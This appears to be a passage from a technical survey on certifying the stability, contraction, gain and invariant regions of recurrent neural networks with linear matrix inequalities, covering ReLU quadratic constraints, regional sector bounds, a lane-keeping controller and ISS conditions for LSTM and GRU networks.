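The third is already quadratic, and its multiplier may have either sign because the expression is exactly zero. The first two are linear, so they do not fit directly into an LMI. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, solve this by multiplying non-negative quantities together. Stack $w - v$ and $w$ for all neurons into one vector $s$. Every entry of $s$ is non-negative, so

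$$s^\top Q s \ge 0$$

for every copositive matrix $Q$, which is a matrix whose quadratic form is non-negative on vectors without negative entries. The matrix with rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ is copositive but not positive semidefinite.

Testing copositivity is co-NP-complete, so Ebihara and colleagues search only for matrices that are the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one without negative entries. With up to two neurons, $Q$ has at most four rows, and every copositive matrix of that size has this form. In a six-neuron network, they varied two of the weights and mapped the region where each test could prove stability. Adding copositive multipliers to Zames–Falb and sector-based multipliers enlarged this region.

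For ReLU, these constraints make the doubly hyperdominant ones redundant. Each off-diagonal entry contributes a non-negative multiple of $w_i(w_j - v_j)$, a product of two non-negative numbers, and the diagonal entries contribute zero. The conditions on row and column sums are therefore unnecessary. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this redundancy for constraints within a single time step.

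The same work describes every quadratic constraint that a ReLU layer satisfies. Once we fix the signs of the $n$ inputs, the layer is linear and the absolute values of the inputs can be any non-negative numbers. A quadratic constraint therefore holds exactly when $2^n$ matrices, one for each sign pattern, are copositive. Only ReLU and its mirror image $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$ satisfy all of these constraints. No quadratic constraint can distinguish the two, because reversing all signs leaves a quadratic form unchanged.

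The complete set of constraints can prove more than the smaller set, which contains only the copositive and complementarity constraints. In an example with four ReLUs and an adjustable feedback strength, the smaller set proved stability for strengths up to about 0.70 and the complete set up to about 1.10. Computing 20 gain bounds took 17.5 seconds with the smaller set and 22.1 seconds with the complete one.

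ReLU constraints can also link time steps. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) derives such constraints for a single ReLU, and *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends them to whole layers. These constraints use the same products as before but take the two factors from different times, as in $w_{i,t}\,w_{j,t-k}$. Each product is non-negative by itself, so these IQCs are hard. They include all the Zames–Falb constraints that hold for a layer of general slope-restricted activations.

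### A stability margin and a gain bound

The researchers tested these methods on a small Lurye system (another spelling of Lur'e), in which one activation receives $-\alpha$ times the output of the linear system

$$G(z) = \frac{2z + 0.92}{z^2 - 0.5z}.$$

The margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which a method proves that the state converges to zero when there is no input. In the table, "filter" means the augmented system above. "Lifting" treats $N$ consecutive steps as one step of a larger system with $N$ copies of the activation, and applies constraints within that larger step.

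| Constraints | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | $N=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any slopes in $[0,1]$, lifting | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| Any slopes in $[0,1]$, filter | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| ReLU, lifting | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| ReLU, filter | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |

With lifting over 12 steps, the ReLU margin reached 181.5, which Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared with a Zames–Falb margin of 1.087. However, the results of Carrasco and colleagues show that 1.087 applies only to odd activations. ReLU is not odd, and the Zames–Falb margin for activations that need not be odd is 0.9115.

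No test for the whole slope-restricted class can prove stability beyond $\alpha = 1.087$, because the identity activation makes the loop unstable there. With ReLU, however, the loop is stable for every $\alpha \ge 0$. The system $G$ responds to an impulse with the positive values 2, 1.92, 0.96 and so on, and ReLU's output is never negative, so the feedback can only lower the activation's input. The activation's output therefore stays below what the decaying initial state alone would produce, and the state converges to zero. The true margin is infinite, although this search proved stability only up to 221.

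The 2026 example is a system with two ReLUs and four slow linear modes. It gives these upper bounds on the gain from input to output:

| Constraints | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any slopes in $[0,1]$, lifting | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| Any slopes in $[0,1]$, filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU, lifting | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU, filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

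Here $N$ is the number of past steps, so both methods coincide at $N=0$. Including a single past step gives most of the improvement. The best bound, 1.136, is at most 14 per cent too high, because a positive impulse on the first input passes straight through the first ReLU to the output, so the gain is at least 1. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that a longer filter never worsens the optimal bound. The solver took 0.46 seconds for $N=0$ and 1.34 seconds for $N=3$.

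### Why most of these constraints cannot prove contraction

The Lurye system with ReLU and $\alpha = 100$ converges to zero from every starting state, but it is not contracting. If we add a constant input of 1 to the neuron, the system has a resting state where the neuron is active. The system is linear near that state, and a small deviation can grow about 199-fold in one step. A certificate of convergence to the origin therefore does not guarantee that two runs with the same non-zero input converge to each other.

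The pairwise and Zames–Falb constraints compare the outputs of one fixed function at different inputs. For differences between two runs, the function from $\Delta v_i$ to $\Delta w_i$ also depends on each neuron's operating point, as Revay and colleagues pointed out, so the lists of $\Delta w_i$ and $\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i$ need not have the same order. Operating points also change over time, which breaks Turner's proof because the convex function $F$ changes from step to step and the terms on the right no longer cancel. The ReLU relations also fail, since $\Delta w_i$ can be negative and $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i)$ can be positive.

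This is the error in the variant of LipSDP that couples neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, refuted it with the two-neuron network

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5,$$

which approximates the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its slope reaches about 0.93. Yet with the coupling matrix

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

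the program accepts any Lipschitz bound above zero, however small. The two neurons have the same input weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount, and the invalid multiplier treats their outputs as if they did too. Their biases, $-1$ and $1$, put them at different points of the tanh curve, but biases do not enter the LMI. In the opening example of this section the same matrix was valid, because there it compared the neurons' actual inputs and outputs within one run.

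Pauli and colleagues also give a pair of ReLU inputs for which the supposedly non-negative expression is negative. The correct value is −3, not the printed −2, but the counterexample still holds. They keep only the diagonal multipliers.

Constant inputs are an intermediate case. Suppose that the network has a resting state at which neuron $k$ receives $v_k^*$. If the neuron's input deviates from $v_k^*$ by $a$, its activation changes by $\sigma(v_k^* + a) - \sigma(v_k^*)$, a function of $a$ that stays the same over time. One can therefore still compare each neuron with its own past, using diagonal matrices $Q_i$ with non-positive weights for $i \ne 0$, but not with neurons that rest at a different point. Such a certificate proves convergence to the resting state for every constant input that has one, but it does not cover varying inputs.

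### Constraints that remain valid for differences

Some constraints that couple neurons do hold for differences. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that any two ReLU neurons satisfy

$$(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2 \ge 0.$$

If the two inputs change in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are non-negative. If they change in opposite directions, $\Delta w_1\Delta w_2$ is at least $\Delta v_1\Delta v_2$, so the left-hand side is at least $\Delta v_1^2 + \Delta v_2^2$.

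They also give the complete set of quadratic constraints on differences. For $n$ ReLUs, it requires $4^n$ copositivity conditions, one for each pair of sign patterns in the two runs, so a test network with three ReLUs needs 64. The table shows the Lipschitz bounds they obtained.

| Constraints on differences | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal multipliers | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal multipliers and the pairwise inequality above | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
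| Complete set, with relaxed copositivity | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |
| Lower bound from ten million random input pairs | 1.1817 | |

The complete set gave the exact constant to four decimal places. It improves on diagonal multipliers only by combining the slope restrictions with less loss, not by using a property specific to ReLU. A ReLU whose input rises from −0.7 to 0.3 has an average slope of 0.3, and other pairs of inputs produce every other slope between 0 and 1. Two runs can place each neuron at any such pair independently, so every quadratic constraint on differences that holds for a ReLU layer also holds for all activations with slopes in $[0,1]$, even if each neuron has a different activation. One can replace the diagonal term in the contraction LMI with the complete set's constraints, which are equally valid there.

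### The cost in variables

For a plain recurrent network with 64 neurons, the number of unknowns, not counting $\gamma$, grows as follows.

| Multipliers | Unknowns in $P$ | Further unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 2,080 | 64 |
| Doubly hyperdominant, one time step | 2,080 | 4,096 |
| Copositive (relaxed) and complementarity, one time step | 2,080 | 16,576 |
| ReLU filter with three past steps | 100,576 | about 45,000 |

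The filter stores 384 extra numbers, so $P$ has 448 rows instead of 64. Lifting keeps $P$ small, but over four steps its multipliers have about 131,000 unknowns. The complete sets are too large to use at this size, since even 20 neurons require about a million copositivity conditions for single runs and about a trillion for differences.

The largest recurrent network in these experiments has six neurons. For larger networks, a practical compromise is to use multipliers that link each neuron to its own past but not to other neurons. With three past steps, this reduces the number of multiplier weights to 448, but $P$ remains large unless one also restricts its structure.

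## Regions the hidden state cannot leave

Contraction and gain certificates compare two runs. A controller's designer may also need to bound a single run, for example to know whether a steering error can ever exceed half a metre while the disturbances stay within known limits. An invariant set, a region that the hidden state cannot leave once inside, can provide this bound. Ellipsoids are convenient for this purpose because a semidefinite program can find one.

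### The inequality for an ellipsoid

We consider the plain network without bias, with $\sigma(0)=0$ and inputs that satisfy $|u_t| \le 1$ at every step. Let $x$ be the current state and $w$ the next one. We look for a positive definite $P$ such that the ellipsoid $V(x) = x^\top P x \le 1$ contains $w$ whenever it contains $x$.

The S-procedure now has three known facts to combine: $1 - V(x) \ge 0$, $1 - |u|^2 \ge 0$, and the sector inequality $w^\top Q(Wx + Uu - w) \ge 0$ with a positive diagonal $Q$. Give the first two the multipliers $a$ and $1-a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, so that the constants cancel. The condition becomes

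$$w^\top P w - a\,x^\top P x - (1-a)|u|^2 + 2\,w^\top Q\,(Wx + Uu - w) \le 0$$

for all vectors $x$, $u$ and $w$, or equivalently

$$\begin{bmatrix} -aP & 0 & W^\top Q \\ 0 & -(1-a)I & U^\top Q \\ QW & QU & P-2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

This is the LMI for the step-by-step gain bound with $\alpha^2 = a$ and $\mu = 1-a$, except that $x$ is now a state instead of the difference between two states.

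For states and inputs of the network, the condition implies

$$V(w) - 1 \le a\,\big(V(x) - 1\big).$$

Outside the ellipsoid, the excess of $V$ over 1 therefore shrinks to at most $a$ times its previous value at every step, so runs from any starting state approach the ellipsoid. Inside, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the next state is also inside. A discrete-time proof needs both cases, because a state just inside the ellipsoid could jump out even if $V$ decreases everywhere outside it.

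If there are biases, the ellipsoid is centred on the network's resting state under zero input, as for input-to-state stability (ISS). The slope condition then implies the sector inequality for deviations from that state.

### Searching for the scalar

As with $\alpha$ in the contraction test, a solver needs a fixed value of $a$, and the choice matters. For the neuron $h_{t+1} = \sigma(0.8\,h_t + u_t)$, the smallest certified interval has the half-width

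$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{(a-0.64)(1-a)}}.$$

This gives 6.2 for $a = 0.7$, 5.0 for $a = 0.8$ and 5.9 for $a = 0.9$. The value for $a = 0.8$ is exact for ReLU, since a constant input of 1 drives the state to 5.

A user can try a grid of values, but a grid doesn't show that nothing better lies between its points. Dinh, Dogadin and Peregudin (2026), in *Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data*, closed this gap for linear systems $x_{t+1} = Fx_t + Eu_t$. With $S = P^{-1}$, their ellipsoid solves

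$$S = \tfrac1a\,F S F^\top + \tfrac{1}{1-a}\,E E^\top.$$

Invariance follows from the matrix $T = [\,FS^{1/2}/\sqrt a,\ E/\sqrt{1-a}\,]$, which satisfies $TT^\top = S$ and so maps the unit ball onto the ellipsoid. A state in the ellipsoid has the form $S^{1/2}v$ with $|v| \le 1$, and the next state is $T$ times the stacked vector $(\sqrt a\,v,\ \sqrt{1-a}\,u)$. This vector has length at most 1, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid.

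To search over $a$, Dinh and colleagues split the objective into two factors, one that never increases with $a$ and one that always increases. Evaluating each factor at the endpoint of an interval where it is smaller gives a lower bound on the objective over the whole interval. Repeated bisection produces a controller that is provably within a chosen tolerance of the best one for this family of ellipsoids. In an example with a position and a velocity, 92 values of $a$ were enough for a tolerance of 0.001, and the objective was about 0.306. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a linear system.

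### Which size to minimise

Many ellipsoids satisfy the LMI, so choosing one requires a measure of size. Minimising $-\log\det P$ gives the ellipsoid with the smallest volume. *LMI-Net* (2026) uses this objective, training a neural network to output solutions of such inequalities with the scalar parameter fixed at 0.1. Volume can mislead when one direction matters more than the others, because an ellipse with half-axes of 100 and 0.01 has the same area as the unit circle.

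Dinh and colleagues instead minimise a trace, the sum of the squared half-axes of the ellipsoid's image in output space. This sum bounds the squared length of the output, but it is generally larger than the largest squared output because it adds up all the squared half-axes.

For a single output $y = g^\top x$, the exact maximum over the ellipsoid is $\sqrt{g^\top P^{-1} g}$. One can minimise it directly, since $|y| \le \gamma$ holds on the ellipsoid exactly when

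$$\begin{bmatrix} P & g \\ g^\top & \gamma^2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

which is linear in $P$ and $\gamma^2$.

### The two-neuron network again

The network with weight rows $(0.5,\,2)$ and $(0,\,0.5)$ contracts with factor 0.61 in the norm weighted by $P = \mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$, as derived earlier. Suppose $U = I$ and the input has weighted norm at most 1, meaning $0.01\,u_1^2 + u_2^2 \le 1$. Each step multiplies the weighted norm of the state by at most 0.61, and the input adds at most 1, so the norm settles below $1/(1-0.61)$, or about 2.56. The ellipsoid of states within this bound allows values up to 25.6 in the first coordinate.

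Comparing this bound with the true maximum shows how loose it is. All weights are non-negative, so the worst inputs for a ReLU network are positive ones that keep both neurons active, and adding up their largest possible effects gives the true maximum. The $|W|$ test gives another invariant set, a box, if we first replace the elliptical input set with the limits $|u_1| \le 10$ and $|u_2| \le 1$.

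| Bound for states that start at zero | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 25.6 | 2.56 |
| Box from $\lvert W\rvert$ | 28 | 2 |
| Largest values with ReLU | 23.3 | 2 |
| Range of tanh | 1 | 1 |

The ellipsoid is about 10 per cent too large in the first coordinate. The intersection of two invariant sets is also invariant, so intersecting the sets in the first two rows proves the bounds 25.6 and 2 together.

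With tanh, the ellipsoid bounds the first neuron more tightly than the activation's own range of $(-1,1)$ only when the weighted input norm stays below about 0.039. Gated networks also have simple boxes that the hidden state cannot leave, such as $[-2,2]^n$ in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026). *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for ReLU networks in a control loop, using solver-based verification methods.

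### A car that keeps its lane

Bounded activations don't limit the states of the machine that a network controls, so ellipsoids are useful for tanh controllers too. In *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, Quan, Kim and Chung (2023) bounded the distance of a simulated car from the centre of its lane. The car model has four states: the lateral offset at a point ahead of the car, the rate of change of the lateral error, the heading error and the yaw rate. A tanh recurrent network receives the offset and the heading error and sets the steering angle. They trained it to imitate a predictive controller that knew the car's future speed, which would be unknown on a real drive. The speed varied between 70 and 100 km/h on recorded Korean highway roads.

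The ellipsoid covers the car's states and the network's hidden state together. Its size changes with the road. If $\varphi_t$ describes the effect of the bends and $d$ is an added disturbance, the certificate proves $V(x_t) \le s_t$ with

$$s_{t+1} = \rho^2 s_t + \mu_d\,|d_{\max}|^2 + \mu_\varphi\,|\varphi_t|^2.$$

Quan and colleagues fixed $\rho = 0.9$ and $\mu_d = \mu_\varphi = 1$, and bounded the disturbance by $d_{\max} = (0.01,\,0.01)$. On a straight road with $\varphi_t = 0$, $s_t$ therefore settles at $0.0002/0.19$, or about 0.001. They then solved a semidefinite program to find the $P$ that minimizes the resulting bound on the lateral offset.

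On a test road with bends and speeds that were not in the training data, the simulated offset stayed within the bound throughout. The evidence is a graph, with no numerical size given for the ellipsoid, so the study demonstrates a valid bound without measuring how loose it is. A search over $\rho$ and the ratio of $\mu_d$ to $\mu_\varphi$ could have tightened it. The printed conditions also require the multiplier matrices to be positive definite, which would leave the LMI without a solution, but the proof only needs them to be symmetric.

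### Sector bounds that hold in a region

Some control loops are stable only near their operating point, and then no global certificate can exist. Consider

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - \tanh(0.7\,x_t).$$

Near zero, the state shrinks by half at each step. But because tanh never exceeds 1, a state that starts at 6 moves to 6.2 and then grows without bound. The sector $[0,1]$ also includes an activation that is always zero, which would reduce the update to $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t$.

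La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, show that this obstacle is general. Their global LMI has a solution only if one quadratic function $V$ decreases both when every activation is the identity and when every activation is switched off. A loop with an integrator, which adds up the tracking error so that the output reaches its target exactly, always fails the second requirement because the integrator keeps its value when the network is switched off.

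Their remedy is to use a narrower sector that holds only for moderate inputs. For example, $\tanh(v)/v$ is at least $1/2$ as long as $|v| \le 1.91$. In general one chooses a lower limit $s_i$ for each neuron, computes the range $|v_i| \le \bar v_i$ in which it holds, and uses

$$(w_i - s_i v_i)(v_i - w_i) \ge 0.$$

This looks circular, because the inequality helps to prove that the state stays in a region where the inequality is true. A second condition resolves the problem. If $C_i$ is the row of weights that produces $v_i$ from the state, one requires

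$$C_i P^{-1} C_i^\top \le \bar v_i^2,$$

so that every state in the ellipsoid keeps the neuron within its range. A run that starts in the ellipsoid then satisfies the narrower sector at the first step, $V$ decreases, the next state is again in the ellipsoid, and the argument repeats.

In the scalar example, the state shrinks if $\tanh(v)/v$ exceeds $2/7$, which holds for $|v| < 3.49$ and thus for $|x| < 4.99$. Runs that start outside this range diverge, so here the method finds the whole region of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the origin.

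La Bella and colleagues prove that such a certificate exists for some ellipsoid, perhaps a very small one, whenever the linearised loop at the origin is stable. The limits $s_i$ enter the LMI nonlinearly, so finding a large ellipsoid requires a search. Their algorithm solves one program for each of a series of limits and keeps the largest ellipsoid, measured by its volume or by the largest ball that fits inside it.

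They also give a condition that needs only one program. It compares the activation with the saturation function and treats the difference as a further nonlinearity. Control theorists already had a regional sector inequality with adjustable bounds for saturation, and for tanh the difference is at most 0.2384 times the input. The program then optimises the region and the sector together. Because the activation fixes the value 0.2384, the program may have no solution even when the linearisation is stable.

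The test case was a simulated process that neutralises an acidic solution, with a flow of alkali as the input and the pH as the output. The model was an echo state network with three states, identified from 30,000 samples, and the controller included an integrator. Consistent with the theory, the global condition had no solution, while both regional conditions produced a controller and an ellipsoid of safe starting states. The single program gave the larger ellipsoid at comparable control performance, but it had numerical problems with more than three network states. The narrowed sectors worked at every size tested, up to 50 states. With either method, requiring better disturbance rejection made the certified region smaller.

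### Disturbances and changing targets

A disturbance sets both a minimum and a maximum size for the region a certificate can cover. If a disturbance of at most 0.3 is added to the scalar loop above, the interval $[-r, r]$ is invariant for every $r$ between about 0.66 and 3.4. The smallest interval bounds the long-run error, and the largest contains the safe starting states. The two coincide when the disturbance bound reaches about 0.49. Above that, no such interval exists, and a constant disturbance can drive the state from zero to infinity.

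Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, add disturbances and measurement noise to the network model. Since the network's state cannot be measured, an observer estimates it by running a copy of the model and correcting it with each measurement. Their certificate is a pair of invariant ellipsoids, one for the estimation error and one for the estimated state around its target. They search for a scalar, $1/(1-a)$ in the notation used here, by raising it in steps, and narrow the sectors only if no value works.

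They prove a regional form of δISS, so they need a lower limit on slopes instead of on $\sigma(v)/v$. The slope limit holds over a smaller range. For tanh, the slope is at least $1/2$ only for $|v| \le 0.88$, less than half the range where $\tanh(v)/v$ is at least $1/2$. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) uses a similar condition, and the range where it holds also shrinks as the bound tightens.

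Their conditions also depend on the target. If a neuron rests at $v_i^*$, its input can move by only $\bar v_i - |v_i^*|$ before the narrower bound may fail. La Bella and colleagues treat stability as independent of the reference. That is safe for a global certificate based on slopes, but a regional certificate for the origin does not necessarily hold for another resting state.

Ravasio and colleagues found that a fixed linear feedback law could bring a pH process, modelled with eight states and five tanh units, to each target only from a limited range of starting points. They then used the ellipsoids inside a predictive controller, which requires the state to be in the certified region only at the end of its plan. Planning three steps ahead enlarged the range, and planning ten steps ahead enlarged it much further, with computation averaging 0.34 seconds per 15-second control step.

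The ellipsoidal shape is still a source of conservatism, because a true region of attraction need not be convex. In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) learn a continuous-time network together with a Lyapunov function $V$, so they don't have to estimate the region after training. They modify the network's output so that the region of attraction is exactly the set where $V < 1$, which can be nonconvex. This set is exact for the learned model, but the region of the physical system that produced the data may differ.

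## Conditions for LSTM and GRU networks

The certificates so far rely on the Lur'e form, which does not fit two of the most widely used recurrent networks, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal passes from one step to the next.

An LSTM has two state vectors, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$. It first computes three gates and a candidate $g_t$:

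$$f_t,\, i_t,\, o_t = \sigma(W_\bullet h_t + U_\bullet u_t + b_\bullet), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g h_t + U_g u_t + b_g).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and each gate has its own weights and bias. The states then change by

$$c_{t+1} = f_t \circ c_t + i_t \circ g_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = o_t \circ \tanh(c_{t+1}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f$ scales the old cell state, the input gate $i$ scales the candidate, and the output gate $o$ scales what appears in the hidden state.

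A GRU has only a hidden state, an update gate $z$ and a reset gate $r$:

$$h_{t+1} = z_t \circ h_t + (1-z_t)\circ g_t, \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g(r_t\circ h_t) + U_g u_t + b_g).$$

In the Lur'e form, each activation takes one number and returns one number. In $f_t \circ c_t$, both factors vary. For two runs $a$ and $b$,

$$f^a c^a - f^b c^b = f^a(c^a - c^b) + (f^a - f^b)\,c^b.$$

The last term grows with the magnitude of the cell state, so no fixed slope interval covers the product at all states. A proof therefore has to bound the states first.

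### From gate bounds to a two-dimensional system

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, assume that the entries of the input lie between −1 and 1. The entries of the hidden state also lie between −1 and 1, because each is a gate value times a tanh. The argument of a forget gate therefore cannot exceed the largest row sum of absolute values in the combined matrix $[W_f\; U_f\; b_f]$. Let $\bar f$ be the logistic function of this number. Define $\bar i$ and $\bar o$ in the same way, and $\bar g$ with tanh in place of the logistic function.

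These bounds give an invariant set for the cell state:

$$|c_j| \le \bar c = \frac{\bar i\,\bar g}{1-\bar f}.$$

A cell state inside this set stays there because $\bar f\,\bar c + \bar i\,\bar g = \bar c$. The states of an LSTM are thus bounded for any weights if the inputs are bounded. Input-to-state stability (ISS) also requires the state to converge to zero without input, so Terzi and colleagues treat the candidate bias $b_g$ as a second, constant input.

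Since $|\tanh x| \le |x|$, the Euclidean norms of the two states satisfy

$$\begin{bmatrix} |c_{t+1}| \\ |h_{t+1}| \end{bmatrix} \le \begin{bmatrix} \bar f & \bar i\,\|W_g\| \\ \bar o\bar f & \bar o\,\bar i\,\|W_g\| \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} |c_t| \\ |h_t| \end{bmatrix} + \text{terms in } |u_t| \text{ and } |b_g|.$$

This comparison system has two variables however many neurons the network has. If its matrix has spectral radius below 1, the LSTM is ISS. The second row is $\bar o$ times the first, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries. The condition is therefore

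$$\bar f + \bar o\,\bar i\,\|W_g\| < 1.$$

If the three gates can each reach 0.9, then $0.9 + 0.81\,\|W_g\|$ must be less than 1, so the norm of the recurrent candidate weights must be below about 0.12. Gates reach 0.9 easily, since the logistic function equals 0.9 at 2.2 and a row of weights and bias whose absolute values sum to 2.2 is enough. If the absolute values in each row sum to 5, the limit on $\|W_g\|$ falls to 0.007.

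A single cell shows that this limit is justified for some weights and too strict for others. Let biases hold all three gates at 0.9, and let the candidate be $\tanh(w h_t)$. With $w = 0.2$, runs without input settle at a cell state of 1.43 or −1.43, depending on the sign of the starting state, so the cell is not ISS and the test correctly rejects it. The test also rejects the cell with $w = -1$, although the gap between any two runs shrinks by at least a tenth per step. Because the norm discards the sign of $w$, the test does not account for the stabilising effect of negative feedback. It also treats a gate that opens only occasionally as if it were always open.

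The group's first condition was stricter still. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, used the sum of the absolute values of all states as a Lyapunov function and required

$$(1+\bar o)\,\bar f < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\bar o)\,\bar i\,\|W_g\|_1 < 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute values. Since $\bar o$ is at least 1/2, the first inequality fails whenever $\bar f$ is 2/3 or more, even if $W_g$ is zero.

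### Comparing two runs of an LSTM

Incremental ISS (δISS) needs the same argument for differences, and the product formula above now matters. The logistic function has slope at most 1/4, so a gap in the hidden state changes the forget gate by at most $\tfrac14\|W_f\|$ times that gap. The change in the gate then multiplies a cell state of size up to $\bar c$. Treating the input gate and the candidate in the same way, Terzi and colleagues bound the effect of a hidden-state gap on the next cell state by the factor

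$$\alpha = \tfrac14\,\bar c\,\|W_f\| + \bar i\,\|W_g\| + \tfrac14\,\bar g\,\|W_i\|.$$

The comparison matrix becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} \bar f & \alpha \\ \bar o\bar f & \bar o\alpha + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\,\|W_o\| \end{bmatrix}.$$

They state the stability of this matrix as two inequalities, but the second follows from the first. What remains is

$$\frac{\bar o\,\alpha}{1-\bar f} + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\,\|W_o\| < 1.$$

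Because $\alpha \ge \bar i\,\|W_g\|$, every LSTM that passes this test also passes the ISS test.

A larger forget gate bound $\bar f$ now tightens the condition in two ways, because $1-\bar f$ also appears in the denominator of $\bar c$. If the gates can reach 0.9 and the candidate can come close to 1, $\|W_f\|$ must be below about 0.05, even if all the other recurrent weights are zero.

δISS also makes the hidden state of a plant model easy to estimate. A copy that receives the same inputs converges to the right state from any starting guess in the invariant set, and Terzi and colleagues speed this up by feeding the output error into the copy's gates.

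### The GRU conditions

GRUs are easier to certify than LSTMs because the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh, with weights $z$ and $1-z$. The box $[-1,1]^n$ is therefore invariant for any network weights. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020) also prove in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* that a trajectory starting outside the box enters it in finite time.

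In the maximum norm, the candidate is at most $\bar r\,\|W_g\|_\infty$ times as large as the state, apart from the input and bias terms. Here $\bar r$ bounds the reset gate, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum of absolute values. If this factor is below 1, averaging with the old state still produces a decrease, so the ISS condition is

$$\bar r\,\|W_g\|_\infty < 1.$$

The update gate affects only the speed of convergence. With $\bar r = 0.9$, the candidate weights may have a norm of up to 1.11. The limit is much lower for an LSTM because its forget and input gates can both be almost fully open at once.

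For δISS, the update gate matters. If it differs between two runs, their states move different distances towards their candidates. The condition for runs that start in the box is

$$\|W_g\|_\infty\big(\bar r + \tfrac14\|W_r\|_\infty\big) < 1 - \frac{1+\bar g}{4(1-\bar z)}\,\|W_z\|_\infty.$$

Bonassi and colleagues also give a version for larger starting regions, which they say may be very conservative.

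### Several layers

In a deep LSTM or GRU, each layer receives the updated hidden state of the layer below as its input. A layer's states never influence the layers below it, so the comparison matrix for the whole network is block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the individual layers' matrices. The whole network therefore passes the test if each layer passes its own.

Bonassi and colleagues proved this for GRUs directly because the general theorem they knew of for chains of δISS systems covered only continuous time. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to LSTMs. A deep network may still forget more slowly than any of its layers. With two layers that each contract with factor $\rho$, the bound decays like $t\rho^t$, as in the two-neuron network analysed earlier.

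The LSTM condition was tested on a real brake-by-wire actuator, in which a motor moves a piston to build up brake pressure. A long pipe separated the master cylinder from the brake caliper, so the two pressures behaved differently. The network had two layers of eight units and predicted both pressures from the piston position. The data came from six 180-second experiments, sampled 200 times a second. The certified network reached a fit of 88.6 per cent, where 100 is perfect. A linear model had larger steady-state errors and sometimes predicted negative pressures. The test did not include an LSTM without the stability condition, so it does not show how much the condition reduced accuracy.

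### Imposing the conditions in training

The conditions are explicit formulas in the weights, so training can enforce them. Bonassi and colleagues first used hard constraints to train a five-cell LSTM, which modelled a simulated pH process with a fit of 98 per cent. Standard neural-network software does not support such constraints, so later work adds a penalty to the loss instead.

For the GRU, let $\nu$ be the left side of the δISS condition minus the right side, so that the condition holds when $\nu < 0$. Bonassi and colleagues add to the prediction error, for each layer, the penalty

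$$\rho^+\big[\max(\nu,-0.05)+0.05\big] + \rho^-\big[\min(\nu,-0.05)+0.05\big],$$

with $\rho^+ = 2\cdot10^{-4}$ and $\rho^- = 2\cdot10^{-6}$. The first term pushes $\nu$ below −0.05, and the much weaker second term rewards going further. The penalty alone guarantees nothing, so training may stop only once every layer satisfies the condition.

They tested the method on a simulation of four connected water tanks with two pumps. They trained a GRU with three layers of seven neurons each to predict two of the water levels, both with and without the penalty.

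| | With the δISS condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Mean squared error on test data | $4.4\cdot10^{-4}$ | $3.9\cdot10^{-4}$ |
| Training epochs | 640 | 383 |
| Residual $\nu$ | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

Imposing the condition lowered the fit by 0.16 percentage points and lengthened training by two thirds. The comparison used only one network of each kind, so a difference in fit this small may be due to chance. Because $1/(1-\bar z)$ grows exponentially with the weights, row sums of about 7 in the update gate are enough to produce the unconstrained network's huge residual. The residual therefore does not show that this network is unstable.

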